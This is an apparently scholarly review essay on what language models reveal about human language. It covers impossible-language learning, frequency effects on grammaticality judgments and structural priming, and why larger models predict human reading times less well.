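In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on the same content in 12 languages, about 10 million words' worth in each. The models had lower perplexity on every real language than on its shuffled and reversed versions, except that swapping neighbouring tokens in Italian made no significant difference. But perplexity did not separate the real languages as a group from the impossible ones. For example, it was lower for English shuffled in groups of three than for normal Russian, Turkish or Arabic.

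Yang and colleagues also tried conceivable orders of adjective, number, determiner and noun that no known language uses. Perplexity did not distinguish these from the orders in real languages, but a test of how well the models generalised did.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found a much weaker preference for real languages over impossible ones. They used Wikipedia text in nine languages and altered it with reversals and displaced markers as well as shuffles. In most cases GPT-2 learned the real and impossible versions about equally easily, and sometimes it learned the impossible one better. Perplexity varied far more between languages than between a language and its own altered versions.

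Some of the disagreement may come from differences in method. Kallini and colleagues shuffled word pieces, which can scatter the parts of "bookshelf" across a sentence, whereas Ziv and colleagues kept whole words together. Ziv and colleagues also seem to have trained each version only once, while Yang and colleagues used three runs and Kallini and colleagues five. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) also found that GPT-2 did better on natural language, with about twice as much prediction error on reversed text, but it too had only one run per condition.

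*Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) describes another recent result, in which models eventually reached similar perplexity on real and altered languages but learned the altered ones more slowly. It also notes that the hardest languages in these studies are those that disturb local patterns. Together, the experiments support the view that models have a modest bias towards keeping related words close, but they do not show that models have a general ability to tell possible languages from impossible ones.

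### Usage-based and generative accounts

Usage-based theories hold that children learn grammar from the language they hear, using general abilities such as noticing patterns and drawing analogies. On this view, frequent patterns become conventions, and competition between forms keeps learners from extending those patterns too far. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) defends an extreme version in which rules and exceptions differ only in frequency. The studies of passives and datives fit the usage-based view well, because models with no built-in list of verb classes learn many of the same exceptions as speakers. These studies show that such learning is possible, but children may learn the exceptions in another way.

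Generative linguists start instead from the fact that languages seem to use only a small part of the range of conceivable grammars. In particular, languages build rules on nested phrases, not on counted positions. The innate constraints that Chomsky proposed would explain this and help explain how children learn so fast. Generative linguists can accept that English speakers must learn about "last" and "donate" from experience, but they think innate constraints are needed to explain why no child ever has to learn a rule about the fourth word after the verb. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) argues that models that learn such rules as readily as natural ones can reveal nothing about the mental structures children use.

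Ziv and colleagues explain what the experiments could show. If a network without built-in grammar had more trouble learning impossible languages, innate linguistic constraints would no longer be needed to explain why those languages don't exist, since a more general bias might be enough. If it learned them just as easily, it would lack whatever steers people away from them and would be a poor model of a child. That result still wouldn't prove the generative account, because the network could be missing either grammar or something as general as a human memory limit.

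In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026), who co-wrote the Kallini study, defend it against Bowers and Mitchell. They reply that all the altered languages were harder than English, and that the study attributed this to biases that happen to suit language and did not deny that learners need biases. They think language models support usage-based approaches, which inspired this kind of system, but they allow that a model might turn out to have learned the structures that generative linguists propose. In their view, we can learn from a model about biases that help with language even if it doesn't share all of ours. That is reasonable, but it gives up the stronger idea that GPT-2's preferences explain which languages exist.

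Some researchers have tried to give models the missing bias. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) prepares a model to favour structures like those of natural language before training it on any natural language, and reports that natural language then becomes easier to learn relative to altered versions. Bowers and Mitchell say that a similar earlier attempt did little to reduce the amount of text a model needs.

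The evidence about people is the weakest part of the dispute. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) criticizes the model experiments for lacking human comparisons. Existing languages are an imperfect substitute, since history and the needs of communication also shape them. Futrell and Mahowald point to a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, in which people learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Critics of language models often cite the same experiment for its brain scans, which showed different activity for the two kinds of rule. But if the argument is about which languages are easier to learn, the learning results matter more.

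## How does frequency affect grammatical preferences in models and people?

Resisting the passive is a property of the particular verb "last", whereas agreement follows a general rule. Anyone who learns that "chafe" is a verb can say "she chafes" without having heard it before. A language model that has learned such a rule should be able to apply it to rare words too, but most tests of grammar can't show whether it does because they mainly use common words.

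In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt all 67 of BLiMP's contrasts at three levels of word frequency. They kept the sentence templates but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives, producing 1,000 pairs per contrast at each level. The common words lie between 3.5 and 5.5 on the Zipf scale, the rare words between 2.4 and 3.2, and the very rare words between 1.2 and 2.2. A typical very rare word occurs about once in 14 million words. One pair compares "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" with "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman", which is ungrammatical because "loll" can't be passive.

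The researchers tested seven base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families, with about 4 to 72 billion parameters. Grammatical sentences became steadily less probable as their words became rarer. From the most common words to the rarest, log probability fell by an average of 2.58 points per word. If these are natural logarithms, the average word became about 13 times less probable.

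Accuracy was only slightly lower with very rare words than with common ones. It fell from 77.5% to 76.0% on average, and by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points depending on the model. Rare words make both sentences in a pair less probable, but the grammatical one usually remains more probable than the other. Larger models did not reliably have smaller drops. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma had the largest drop, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had the smallest.

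The models can't have relied much on familiar word combinations. White and Arase looked up pairs of linked words, such as a verb and its object, in a large collection of American English. The collection lacked 18% of the pairs from sentences with common words and 86% of the pairs from sentences with very rare words. The extra tokens in rare words don't explain the drop in accuracy, because the average drop was larger among sentences with similar numbers of tokens, at 2.4 points instead of 1.5.

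### Which contrasts suffer?

The average drop is small, but accuracy fell sharply on some contrasts and rose on others. The table shows how accuracy changed from common to very rare words on five of these contrasts for six of the models. White and Arase scored each pair by string probability and also by asking the model whether each sentence was grammatically acceptable. In the second method, a model was correct if it gave "Yes" a higher probability for the grammatical sentence than for the ungrammatical one.

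| Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical version | Change, string probability | Change, yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supergirl imagines some widower deceives himself | Some widower imagines a supergirl deceives himself | −9.9 | −17.9 |
| These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman | … were lolled by the gasman | −14.1 | −15.1 |
| Shysters thieve | Shysters chasten | −1.6 | −14.4 |
| Every opa isn't slicing himself | … isn't slicing itself | −7.5 | −8.5 |
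| A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes | … the maskers chafe | +9.1 | +5.0 |

Judging the first four contrasts requires knowledge of particular words. A reader has to know that a widower is a man, that "chasten" needs an object, or that an opa is a grandfather. A reader can judge the last contrast from the endings of "yokel" and "chafes" alone, without knowing what the words mean.

Rare words can make subject-verb agreement easier for models. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the familiar sequence "sergeants have" may lead a model to choose "have" instead of "has". The version with very rare words describes a gamine who had homogenized most zombis, and "zombis have" is an unfamiliar sequence. Putting such a clause between subject and verb lowered performance by 24.3 points with common words, but by 17.1 points with very rare ones.

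The largest drop in string-probability accuracy, 24.4 points, probably reflects word frequency rather than grammar. This contrast pairs sentences like "All girls are tedious to treasure" with ungrammatical ones containing words like "supposed". English has very few rare words like "supposed", so White and Arase had to use some from outside the intended frequency range. As a result, the ungrammatical sentence probably often contained the more common word. On a related contrast, where words like "supposed" belong in the grammatical sentence, accuracy rose by 12.2 points.

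The scoring method also changes which contrasts seem to suffer. The shyster contrast looks stable when scored by string probability, but accuracy had less room to fall because the six models were only 67% accurate on it even with common words, compared with 87% when asked. The gap between the two methods was much larger for the instruction-tuned version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma, which scored 58.9% by probability and 88.3% when asked, averaged over all the contrasts and frequency levels. White and Arase write that tuning consistently reduced accuracy measured by probability, but in their figures Llama's accuracy rose slightly, from 75.3% to 76.4%.

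### Do people have the same trouble?

Three native English speakers judged 720 of the pairs, including 180 from the original BLiMP. The pairs came from 12 contrasts. White and Arase chose eight of these because the models did worse on them with rare words. The speakers could pick either sentence or answer "can't decide".

On those eight contrasts, people did worse with rare words too. On the pairs they could decide, their accuracy fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with very rare ones. The share they couldn't decide rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, and with the rarest words they mostly said it was because they didn't know the vocabulary. On three contrasts where the models had been stable, people's accuracy stayed at about 98%.

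If people had guessed on every undecided pair and got half of them right, their accuracy on the eight contrasts would have fallen from about 90% to 75% as words became rarer. The models' accuracy on the same pairs, when prompted, fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. White and Arase warn against comparing the two levels directly, because people could decline to answer and models could not. There were also only three people, and they saw different sentences at each frequency level. Still, these results don't suggest that very rare words lowered the models' accuracy more than people's. People may simply know fewer of those words.

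Some test sentences are also doubtful. The test counts "A bhikkhuni [Buddhist nun] imagines every songster edifies herself" as ungrammatical, but a songster can be a woman. When the researchers kept only pairs for which at least two of the three people chose the intended sentence, the models' drop on the eight contrasts shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2.

Other research on people finds that frequency matters, though usually less than grammar. According to *DaLA* (2025), which tests models on Danish, a 2024 study by Ken Ramshøj Christensen and Anne Mette Nyvad found that grammatical rules predict acceptability more consistently than frequency does. But Poliak, Chen and Gibson (2025), in *Word and construction probabilities explain the acceptability of certain long-distance dependency structures*, use frequency to explain differences that linguists have often attributed to grammar. For example,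 "What did Mary whine that John bought?" sounds worse than the same question with "say" instead of "whine".

### Common forms that crowd out rare ones

Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) found much larger frequency effects on subject-verb agreement in an earlier study, *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*. They trained versions of BERT on Wikipedia and tested whether the models chose the right form of a hidden verb. Some test sentences were nonsense, such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect", so that the models could use only the subject to choose the form.

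BERT usually chose the correct verb form even when the subject and verb had never appeared together in its training text. On nonsense sentences, its error rate was 17.6% for these new combinations and 15.6% for familiar ones. A system that only memorised which subjects go with which verb forms would get half of the new combinations wrong.

BERT had more trouble when one form of a verb was much more common than the other. "Combat" appears 102 times as often as "combats" in the training text, partly because it is also a noun. When the correct form was at least 16 times as common as its competitor, BERT made errors in 2.2% of the nonsense sentences. When the competitor was at least 16 times as common, the error rate was 62.5%, which is worse than guessing. Research on children's language has also found that frequent forms reduce errors where they are correct and cause errors where they are not.

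To test whether frequency caused the errors, Wei and colleagues changed how often verb forms appeared in BERT's training text. They found separate effects of a form's own frequency and its frequency relative to the competing form. Rare forms led to errors mainly because BERT hadn't learned whether they were singular or plural. The effect of relative frequency arose because BERT didn't overcome its strong preference for the more common form, even where the rule required the other one.

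This may help explain why models still handled agreement so well with the very rare words in FreqBLiMP. Those words differ in frequency by at most a factor of ten, so if both forms of a verb had to fall within that range, neither could be 16 times as common as the other. The models are also much larger than BERT and learned from far more text.

### Can stored examples make up for rarity?

According to one theory of human memory, the brain learns general patterns slowly but can also store single experiences quickly. Someone who has encountered a rare word only twice might therefore use it correctly by remembering those two occasions. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested whether combining the two kinds of learning in a similar way would help language models.

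The study used a language model with an added store of examples. For each position in a stored text, the store holds the model's internal representation of the preceding context and the token that came next. When the model processes a new sentence, it looks up the 16 most similar contexts and uses the tokens that followed them to compute a second set of probabilities for the next token. The final prediction gives this second set a weight of 25% and the model's own probabilities a weight of 75%.

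The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on minimal pairs from BLiMP and two other collections.

| | Common words, model alone | Common words, with examples | Rare words, model alone | Rare words, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 96% | 95% | 71% | 83% |
| Wh-questions | 93% | 93% | 69% | 74% |
| Relative clauses | 89% | 95% | 41% | 70% |

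The examples roughly halved the gap for agreement and relative clauses but did not close it for any of the three. Results were similar for a small GPT-2 trained on 50 million words of child-directed speech, where the gap for agreement shrank from 31 points to 14.

The examples helped mainly when they had the same structure as the test sentence. Choosing examples by word meaning alone mostly left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. For rare words, random examples with the same structure helped more than examples with closely matching word meanings but a different structure. For example, if the test sentence has a relative clause about an unfamiliar animal, another relative clause helps the model more than another sentence about animals.

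Liu and Kim found far larger gaps between common and rare words than those in FreqBLiMP, even without retrieval. This may be partly because their models are older and smaller. They also sorted existing sentences by average word frequency, whereas White and Arase generated new ones from the same templates, so the rare-word sentences in Liu and Kim's study may have been harder in other ways. The study tested no people, so it shows that stored examples could help a learner cope with rare words, but not that people use them this way.

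### Correcting a sentence's probability

Minimal pairs largely avoid the problem of frequency, but researchers who want to compare a model's score for a single sentence with a human rating need some other way to remove the effect of rare words. The usual method is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein introduced in 2012:

SLOR = (p − u) / ℓ

Here p is the log probability that the model gives the sentence, and ℓ is the number of tokens. u is the sum of the log probabilities that the tokens would have without any context, which depend only on how common each token is. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) explains the idea with two sentences that differ only in whether they mention France or Tuvalu. The sentences are equally fluent, even though Tuvalu is a rarer word.

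SLOR assumes that a word's rarity lowers p and u by the same amount. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced this assumption with two numbers that they estimated separately for each model:

MORCELA = (p − βu + γ) / ℓ

The number β controls how strongly the formula corrects for frequency, and γ adjusts the correction for length. Setting β to 1 and γ to 0 gives SLOR. The researchers chose the values that best predicted people's ratings of 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*. For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, β was about 0.65 and γ about 11.6.

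The following example uses these values with invented natural log probabilities, and treats each word as one token.

| | She lives in France | She lives in Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability from the model, p | −18 | −22 |
| Log probability without context, u | −28 | −34 |
| SLOR, (p − u) / 4 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| MORCELA, (p − 0.65u + 11.6) / 4 | 2.95 | 2.93 |

By raw probability, "She lives in France" scores higher than "She lives in Tuvalu". Without context, "Tuvalu" is 6 points less probable than "France", but after "She lives in" the difference is only 4, because the context makes place names more likely. SLOR still adds back all 6 points, so it overcorrects and scores the Tuvalu sentence higher. MORCELA gives the two sentences almost the same score.

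Larger models are better at using context to predict rare words, such as the name of a chemical in a scientific article, so they need less correction. The best value of β fell from about 0.89 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.65 for the largest. A fixed correction therefore suits small models better than large ones, and can make a large model look less like people than it is.

SLOR also overcorrects for length. A model has little context for the first few words of a sentence, so it predicts them barely better than their frequency alone would. These words make up more of a short sentence, which probably explains why SLOR scores short sentences too low. Adding γ before dividing by length raises the scores of short sentences more than those of long ones. With γ at 11.6, a 4-token sentence gains 2.9 points and a 20-token sentence gains about 0.6. Adding γ accounted for most of the improvement,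 and changing β alone helped very little.

For the two largest Pythia models, MORCELA's correlation with human ratings was 0.17 higher than SLOR's. The best correlation was about 0.66, compared with 0.86 between the ratings of two halves of the human participants. Larger models generally matched the ratings better, but they tend to predict reading times worse.

Being fitted to human ratings gives MORCELA an advantage, but Tjuatja and colleagues measured the correlations on held-out sentences. Its main practical drawback is that someone has to collect ratings before using it on a new model or language. SLOR needs no ratings, and *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) still used it to control for frequency and length. However, *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that SLOR performed poorly with the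 models it tested.

### Rare structures leave a stronger trace

Frequency also affects how much reading a sentence changes the grammatical preferences of people and models. People tend to reuse sentence structures they have just encountered, which is called structural priming. After reading the prime "Alice gave Bob a book", they become more likely to say "The student sent the professor a letter" rather than "The student sent a letter to the professor".

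People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered, and this priming is stronger when the structure was unexpected. Psycholinguists call this the inverse frequency effect. "Give" usually appears in the form "gave Bob a book", so "gave a book to Bob" primes its own structure more strongly than "gave Bob a book" does. One explanation is that people constantly predict what they will hear and adjust their expectations when they are wrong, with larger errors causing larger adjustments. A rival theory holds that a recently used structure stays active in memory for a while, which by itself wouldn't explain why surprising primes have a stronger effect.

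Zhou, Frank and McCoy looked for the same effect in seven language models in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (2025). They built 92,400 combinations of prime and target sentences from 22 verbs, never using the same verb in both. For each prime verb, they measured how strongly the model initially preferred the "to" form and how the prime changed its preference in the next sentence.

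All the models showed ordinary priming. The three GPT-2 models showed no reliable inverse frequency effect, but the Llama 2 models and GPT-3 did, most clearly when the recipient was a pronoun. For example, after a prime like "gave him a book", the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was less likely to choose the "to" form if the prime's verb normally favoured that form. The difference between the verbs that most strongly favoured each form was about 10 percentage points. The evidence was weaker without pronouns, and some of the effects that Zhou and colleagues mark as significant have confidence intervals that include zero.

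*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) also found stronger priming from surprising sentences and from verbs used in their less preferred form. Two studies have therefore found this effect, though both tested the same kind of verb.

It is less clear whether models and people produce the effect in the same way. A model's parameters don't change while it reads a prompt, so any learning from the prime must happen in its calculations. Zhou, Frank and McCoy infer that the larger models calculate something like a prediction error. But a system that weighed evidence sensibly could behave the same way without learning from errors. For example, if "give" appears in a sentence structure that is unusual for it, the verb can't explain the choice, so the system could infer that the writer may generally prefer that structure.

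In a follow-up, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) looked for the error inside Llama 2. They averaged the model's internal representations after several primes with the same verb and structure, then added this average to the model's representation of a new sentence that had no prime. From about the middle layers onwards, this was enough to produce ordinary priming.

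The inverse frequency effect did not appear. Representations taken from "to" sentences whose verbs already favoured "to" pushed the model further towards that form, when they should have pushed it less. The representations contained information about how unexpected the prime was, but this did not affect which structure the model preferred next.

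## Why do better language models predict human reading times less well?

Larger models match people's acceptability ratings better than small ones do, but they predict reading times worse. The second result was surprising because, for years, better models had predicted reading times better. In 2018, Adam Goodkind and Klinton Bicknell found a roughly linear relationship between how well a language model predicted text and how well its surprisal fitted reading times. Surprisal theory would lead one to expect this, because if people slow down at words they find improbable, better estimates of probability should give better estimates of the slowdown.

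Exceptions began to appear around 2020, and from about 2022 most studies of English found that better models predicted reading times less well. The newer studies used larger models, trained on far more text and based on the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Oh and Linzen show both trends in one graph, using Pythia models of different sizes at different points in training. As the models get better at predicting words, their fit to reading times from the Natural Stories and Dundee corpora first improves and then worsens. The turning point comes after about two billion tokens of training, so the early studies were right about the models they used.

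The reversal does not seem to depend on large models having memorised the test passages, some of which are freely available online. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* reports that a 2025 study still found it in models whose training text excluded those passages.

### The trouble with rare words

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, worked out which words are responsible for the poorer predictions. They compared 25 models from four families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia), with 70 million to 66 billion parameters. They used Natural Stories, Dundee and two further eye-tracking corpora: Provo, in which 84 people read 55 short passages, and GECO, in which 14 people read an Agatha Christie novel.

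Researchers fitted the usual regression for reading times, with surprisal included, to each model and corpus. They compared the predicted times with the measured ones and sorted the words into five equal groups by frequency. In all four corpora, the errors were largest for the rarest fifth of words. The difference between small and large models was also greatest in this group, so rare words account for most of the larger models' poorer predictions. The large errors alone would not show this, because reading times for rare words could be hard to predict whatever the model's size.

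Oh and Linzen's example is the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". Many readers never learned where Presley was born, or have forgotten. The fact probably appears many times in a large model's training data. The table uses invented numbers and ignores the effects of word length and frequency. Each predicted time is 250 milliseconds plus 5 milliseconds per bit of surprisal for the small model, or 8 per bit for the large one.

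| | Measured time | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| city | 270 ms | 4 bits, so 270 ms | 4 bits, so 282 ms |
| Tupelo | 310 ms | 12 bits, so 310 ms | 1 bit, so 258 ms |

The large model gives "Tupelo" a probability of one half, so the regression predicts almost no slowdown and underestimates the reading time by 52 milliseconds. The regression also gets "city" wrong, even though both models give that word the same surprisal. A large model's surprisals are lower overall, so the best-fitting regression needs more milliseconds per bit to reach the same average reading time, which makes its predictions for common words too long. Oh and colleagues found that large models underestimated reading times mainly for rare words and overestimated them for more common ones.

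The saved copies of the Pythia models show when this begins. During the first 256 training steps, or about half a billion tokens, models of every size mostly learned to predict common tokens. They then learned to predict rarer ones, and up to step 1,000 this improved the fit to reading times, mainly for rare words. Small and large models differed little at this stage. From step 2,000, or about four billion tokens, the large models' surprisals dropped below those of the small ones, most of all for rare words. The errors in predicted reading times grew again, fastest for the large models.

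Some knowledge of rare words helps a model predict human reading times, but after training on 300 billion tokens, the models have far too much of it.

The maintainers of Natural Stories announced in May 2025 that its original self-paced reading times were off by one word, as *surprisal is Not a Theory* points out. Researchers had been matching each word's surprisal with the time for a neighbouring word, yet surprisal still seemed to predict reading times, perhaps partly because slowdowns often continue onto the next word. The article argues that this should make people reconsider what such a fit means, and not just rerun their analyses. The reversal doesn't depend on this corpus, because Oh and colleagues also found it in the three eye-tracking corpora.

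### Frequency effects that surprisal leaves out

If surprisal theory is right, a word's frequency should affect reading time only by affecting how probable the word is in context. Adding frequency to a regression that already includes a good measure of surprisal should therefore not improve its predictions of reading times. But Cory Shain found in 2024 that it often does. In 2025, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that adding the frequencies of single words and word pairs improves the regression more when the surprisal comes from a language model that is better at predicting text.

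Oh and colleagues offer two interpretations. Frequency may have an effect of its own, because rare words take longer to recognise however predictable they are. Or people's expectations may favour common words more than a large model's probabilities do. In that case, the extra effect of frequency would come from using the wrong model, and would disappear with a model that had human-like expectations. Reading times alone can't easily settle this, because nobody has an independent measure of readers' expectations that is precise enough for rare words.

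### Too much memory

Oh and Linzen trace the reversal to two kinds of memory. The first is long-term memory of the training text, as in the Tupelo example. Models can learn some passages after only a few exposures and later reproduce long ones word for word. They would have the same advantage with idioms and with famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence.

Some direct evidence supports the idea that a model needs roughly the same knowledge as a reader to predict their reading times well. Proper names are much more predictable to large models than to readers, and the gap grows with model size. In a 2026 study, Iza Škrjanec and Vera Demberg gave models extra training on text from specialised fields such as biology and physics. A moderate amount improved the fit to the reading times of experts in those fields, but too much made it worse.

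The second kind is short-term memory of the text so far. A Transformer can directly access its representations of every earlier word in its context, which can be many thousands of words long, and these representations don't fade as human memories do. When researchers gave models texts with repeated passages, the models gave the repeated words a probability close to one. People predicted them much less accurately, and they sped up less on a second reading than they would have if they had remembered the exact words.

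Oh and Linzen describe the evidence as observational and preliminary. Most of it comes from ordinary texts that nobody designed to test memory.

Oh and colleagues tested the role of short-term memory by limiting the Pythia models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens. Surprisal for rare words rose, and it rose most in the large models, so large models make more use of distant text. Even with only nine tokens, however, they predicted rare words better than small models did, so a longer memory for the text is only part of their advantage.

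Several studies have found that restricting a model's context also improves its fit to reading times. In 2022, Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues got a better fit by giving models only a few recent words, and others have done so by giving more weight to recent words. But *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that building forgetting into a model made the fit worse.

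*Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* may explain some of this disagreement. It tested four sizes of GPT-2 with 28 context lengths, from 1 to 1,023 tokens. In most of the data, fit reached a small peak at about two to four tokens, dipped, and then rose again beyond about 20 tokens. Fit was best overall with 500 to 1,000 tokens. A study that compared only short contexts could easily have concluded that less context gives a better fit.

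A longer context may help because readers keep track of the people and things in a story. Most readers of "Mary pushed Sue. The poor girl" take the girl to be Sue, and that shapes what they expect next. To test this, the study replaced repeated mentions of people and things with pronouns in the text given to GPT-2, then compared GPT-2's surprisal with the reading times of people who had read the original. The replacement reduced the advantage of the longer context by 20% to 40%, considerably more than a control change did.

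I find this fairly convincing evidence against simply cutting off a model's context. It is weaker evidence against Oh and Linzen, because they suggest more selective kinds of forgetting and because 1,000 tokens is short compared with what current models can use. The longer context also lowered surprisal most for proper names but didn't reliably improve the predicted reading times for those words, which supports Oh and Linzen.

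### Why people's own guesses do no better

If models know too much, people's own guesses about the next word should predict reading times better than the models do. Nair and Oh tested this by comparing how well cloze answers and surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 predicted six sets of reading times. GPT-2 surprisal did better on all four eye-tracking sets. The two measures did not differ significantly on the two self-paced reading sets, and neither predicted those times well.

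They then changed GPT-2's probabilities in three ways to find out where its advantage comes from:

- They drew as many sample words from GPT-2 as there had been human answers and estimated its probabilities from those samples alone.
- They grouped GPT-2's tokens into 80 clusters of similar meaning and gave each word the probability of its whole cluster, so that "couch" and "sofa" might count as the same prediction.
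- They gave all tokens that occur less than ten times per million words the same tiny probability.

Each change made the fit significantly worse. With the limited samples, GPT-2 no longer predicted reading times better than the cloze answers did. Much of its advantage therefore comes from the poor resolution of the cloze task, and a far larger cloze experiment might do as well or better. But even a huge sample of considered answers might not capture the quick expectations people have while reading.

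The third change is consistent with the finding that rare words cause the worse fit, because it removed nearly everything that a small model learns about them. In the saved copies of Pythia, too, learning about rare words first improved the fit to reading times and later reduced it.

These results don't show that readers distinguish "couch" from "sofa" as finely as GPT-2 does. The finer probabilities might predict reading times for another reason, such as the extra information they carry about word frequency.

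### Do readers rely on short word sequences?

In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, James Michaelov and Roger Levy suggest instead that reading times depend largely on simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. On this account, models predict reading times less well later in training because they rely less on these statistics, whether or not they have learned more than the reader has.

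The eyes usually stay on a word for less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs more than 100 milliseconds to prepare the next eye movement. Michaelov and Levy calculate that readers decide to leave a typical word at most 450 milliseconds after their eyes landed on the previous one. At that point the brain is still producing its N400 response to the previous word, so they argue that the reader may not have worked out what the sentence means so far. Predicting the next word from the last one or two, however, requires only identifying those words.

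To test the idea, they first calculated n-gram surprisal from counts of word sequences in collections of up to trillions of tokens. Surprisal based on single words and word pairs correlated best with the Provo reading times, and the correlation grew progressively weaker for longer sequences. Then, for each saved copy of a neural model, they measured how closely its surprisal correlated with reading times and with n-gram surprisal. The table shows how strongly these two correlations were related across the copies, using first-pass times.

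| Model family and corpus | Single words | Word pairs | Word triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Provo | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Pythia, GECO | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Open GPT-2, Provo | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Open GPT-2, GECO | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemstone, Provo | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemstone, GECO | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

These extremely high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the saved copies of a model come from the same training run and so are not independent tests. Anything else that peaks at about the same point in training, such as how closely the model's knowledge of rare words matches people's, would correlate with the fit almost as well. The study also used raw correlations with reading times, without first accounting for word length or frequency, which favors any measure that resembles frequency.

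Michaelov and Levy accept that people use more than n-grams, since longer-range relations also affect reading, and they note that more powerful models better predict other measures of language processing. They also found that neural models, at their best, correlate slightly more with reading times than plain n-grams do. This could be because neural models handle rare sequences better, or because they also learn which words are related in meaning.

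### Evidence from the inner layers

A model computes its prediction in a series of layers, and researchers normally use only the probabilities from the last one. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) also used probabilities from earlier layers, which they got with a technique called the logit lens. It applies the model's final step to the internal representation at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between.

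They did this for 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters. The table shows the average fit to human data at different depths for three of their datasets. The numbers are comparable only within a row. In the Maze task, people read by repeatedly choosing which of two words continues the sentence.

| | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee, eye tracking | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
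| Natural Stories, self-paced | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |

In the last two rows, which concern the same stories, early layers best fitted the times from ordinary self-paced reading, while late layers best fitted the slower, more deliberate Maze choices. Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that quick responses reflect an early stage of processing, so the final layer is the wrong comparison for them. When each model's best layer was used, large models predicted human data at least as well as small ones. However, for one set of isolated sentences, late layers best fitted both eye movements and self-paced reading.

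This result usefully corrects the claim that large models have nothing human-like about them. But a large model has more layers to choose from, up to 64 in this study, so picking the best one after looking at the reading times gives it an advantage. The original puzzle also remains, because early layers are worse at predicting text. Cruder predictions still match quick reading better, as we would expect from the n-gram account.

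### A different pattern in Chinese

The evidence so far on the reversal's causes comes mainly from English. In 2026, *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* trained five Chinese models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens and tested them on three eye-tracking corpora. The table shows how much surprisal improved predictions of the total time people spent on each word. Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

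| Parameters | 14 million | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopaedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The reversal was clear for the encyclopaedia-style passages and milder for the news reports. For the novel, larger models predicted reading times better throughout, and further training barely worsened the predictions.

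The n-gram account has trouble explaining the results for the novel and the news reports. In the largest model, the correlation with word-triple surprisal fell by 0.19 on both, but the fit to total reading time dropped by 24% from its peak on the news reports and by only 3% on the novel. In the other two corpora, the study found that fit and similarity to n-grams declined together, even with controls for word length and frequency. The n-gram counts came from Wikipedia, however, which may be a poor guide to the language of a detective novel.

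The memory account doesn't obviously explain the difference either. These models could use at most 256 tokens of context, so the reversal doesn't require perfect memory of a long text. The type of text can't be the whole explanation, because Oh and colleagues found the reversal among English readers of a detective novel. It may still contribute, since encyclopaedia passages contain more obscure facts than most novels, which would fit the idea that large models have learned too many facts.

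### How to separate the explanations

The accounts overlap because a model that learns obscure facts also moves away from n-gram statistics. Separating them will take experiments designed to do so. Oh and Linzen suggest recording people's reading times on factual sentences and then asking which facts they already knew.

The same experiment could test the n-gram account. In "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", the helpful words come early, and the two or three words just before "Tupelo" give no clue that the sentence is about Presley. If people who know the fact read "Tupelo" faster on the first pass, short sequences can't fully explain reading times. The experiment would also need a control sentence like "She drove through the city of Tupelo", to check whether those people read the name faster simply because they are more used to it. If knowing the fact made no difference on the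 first pass but reduced later rereading, that would support Michaelov and Levy.

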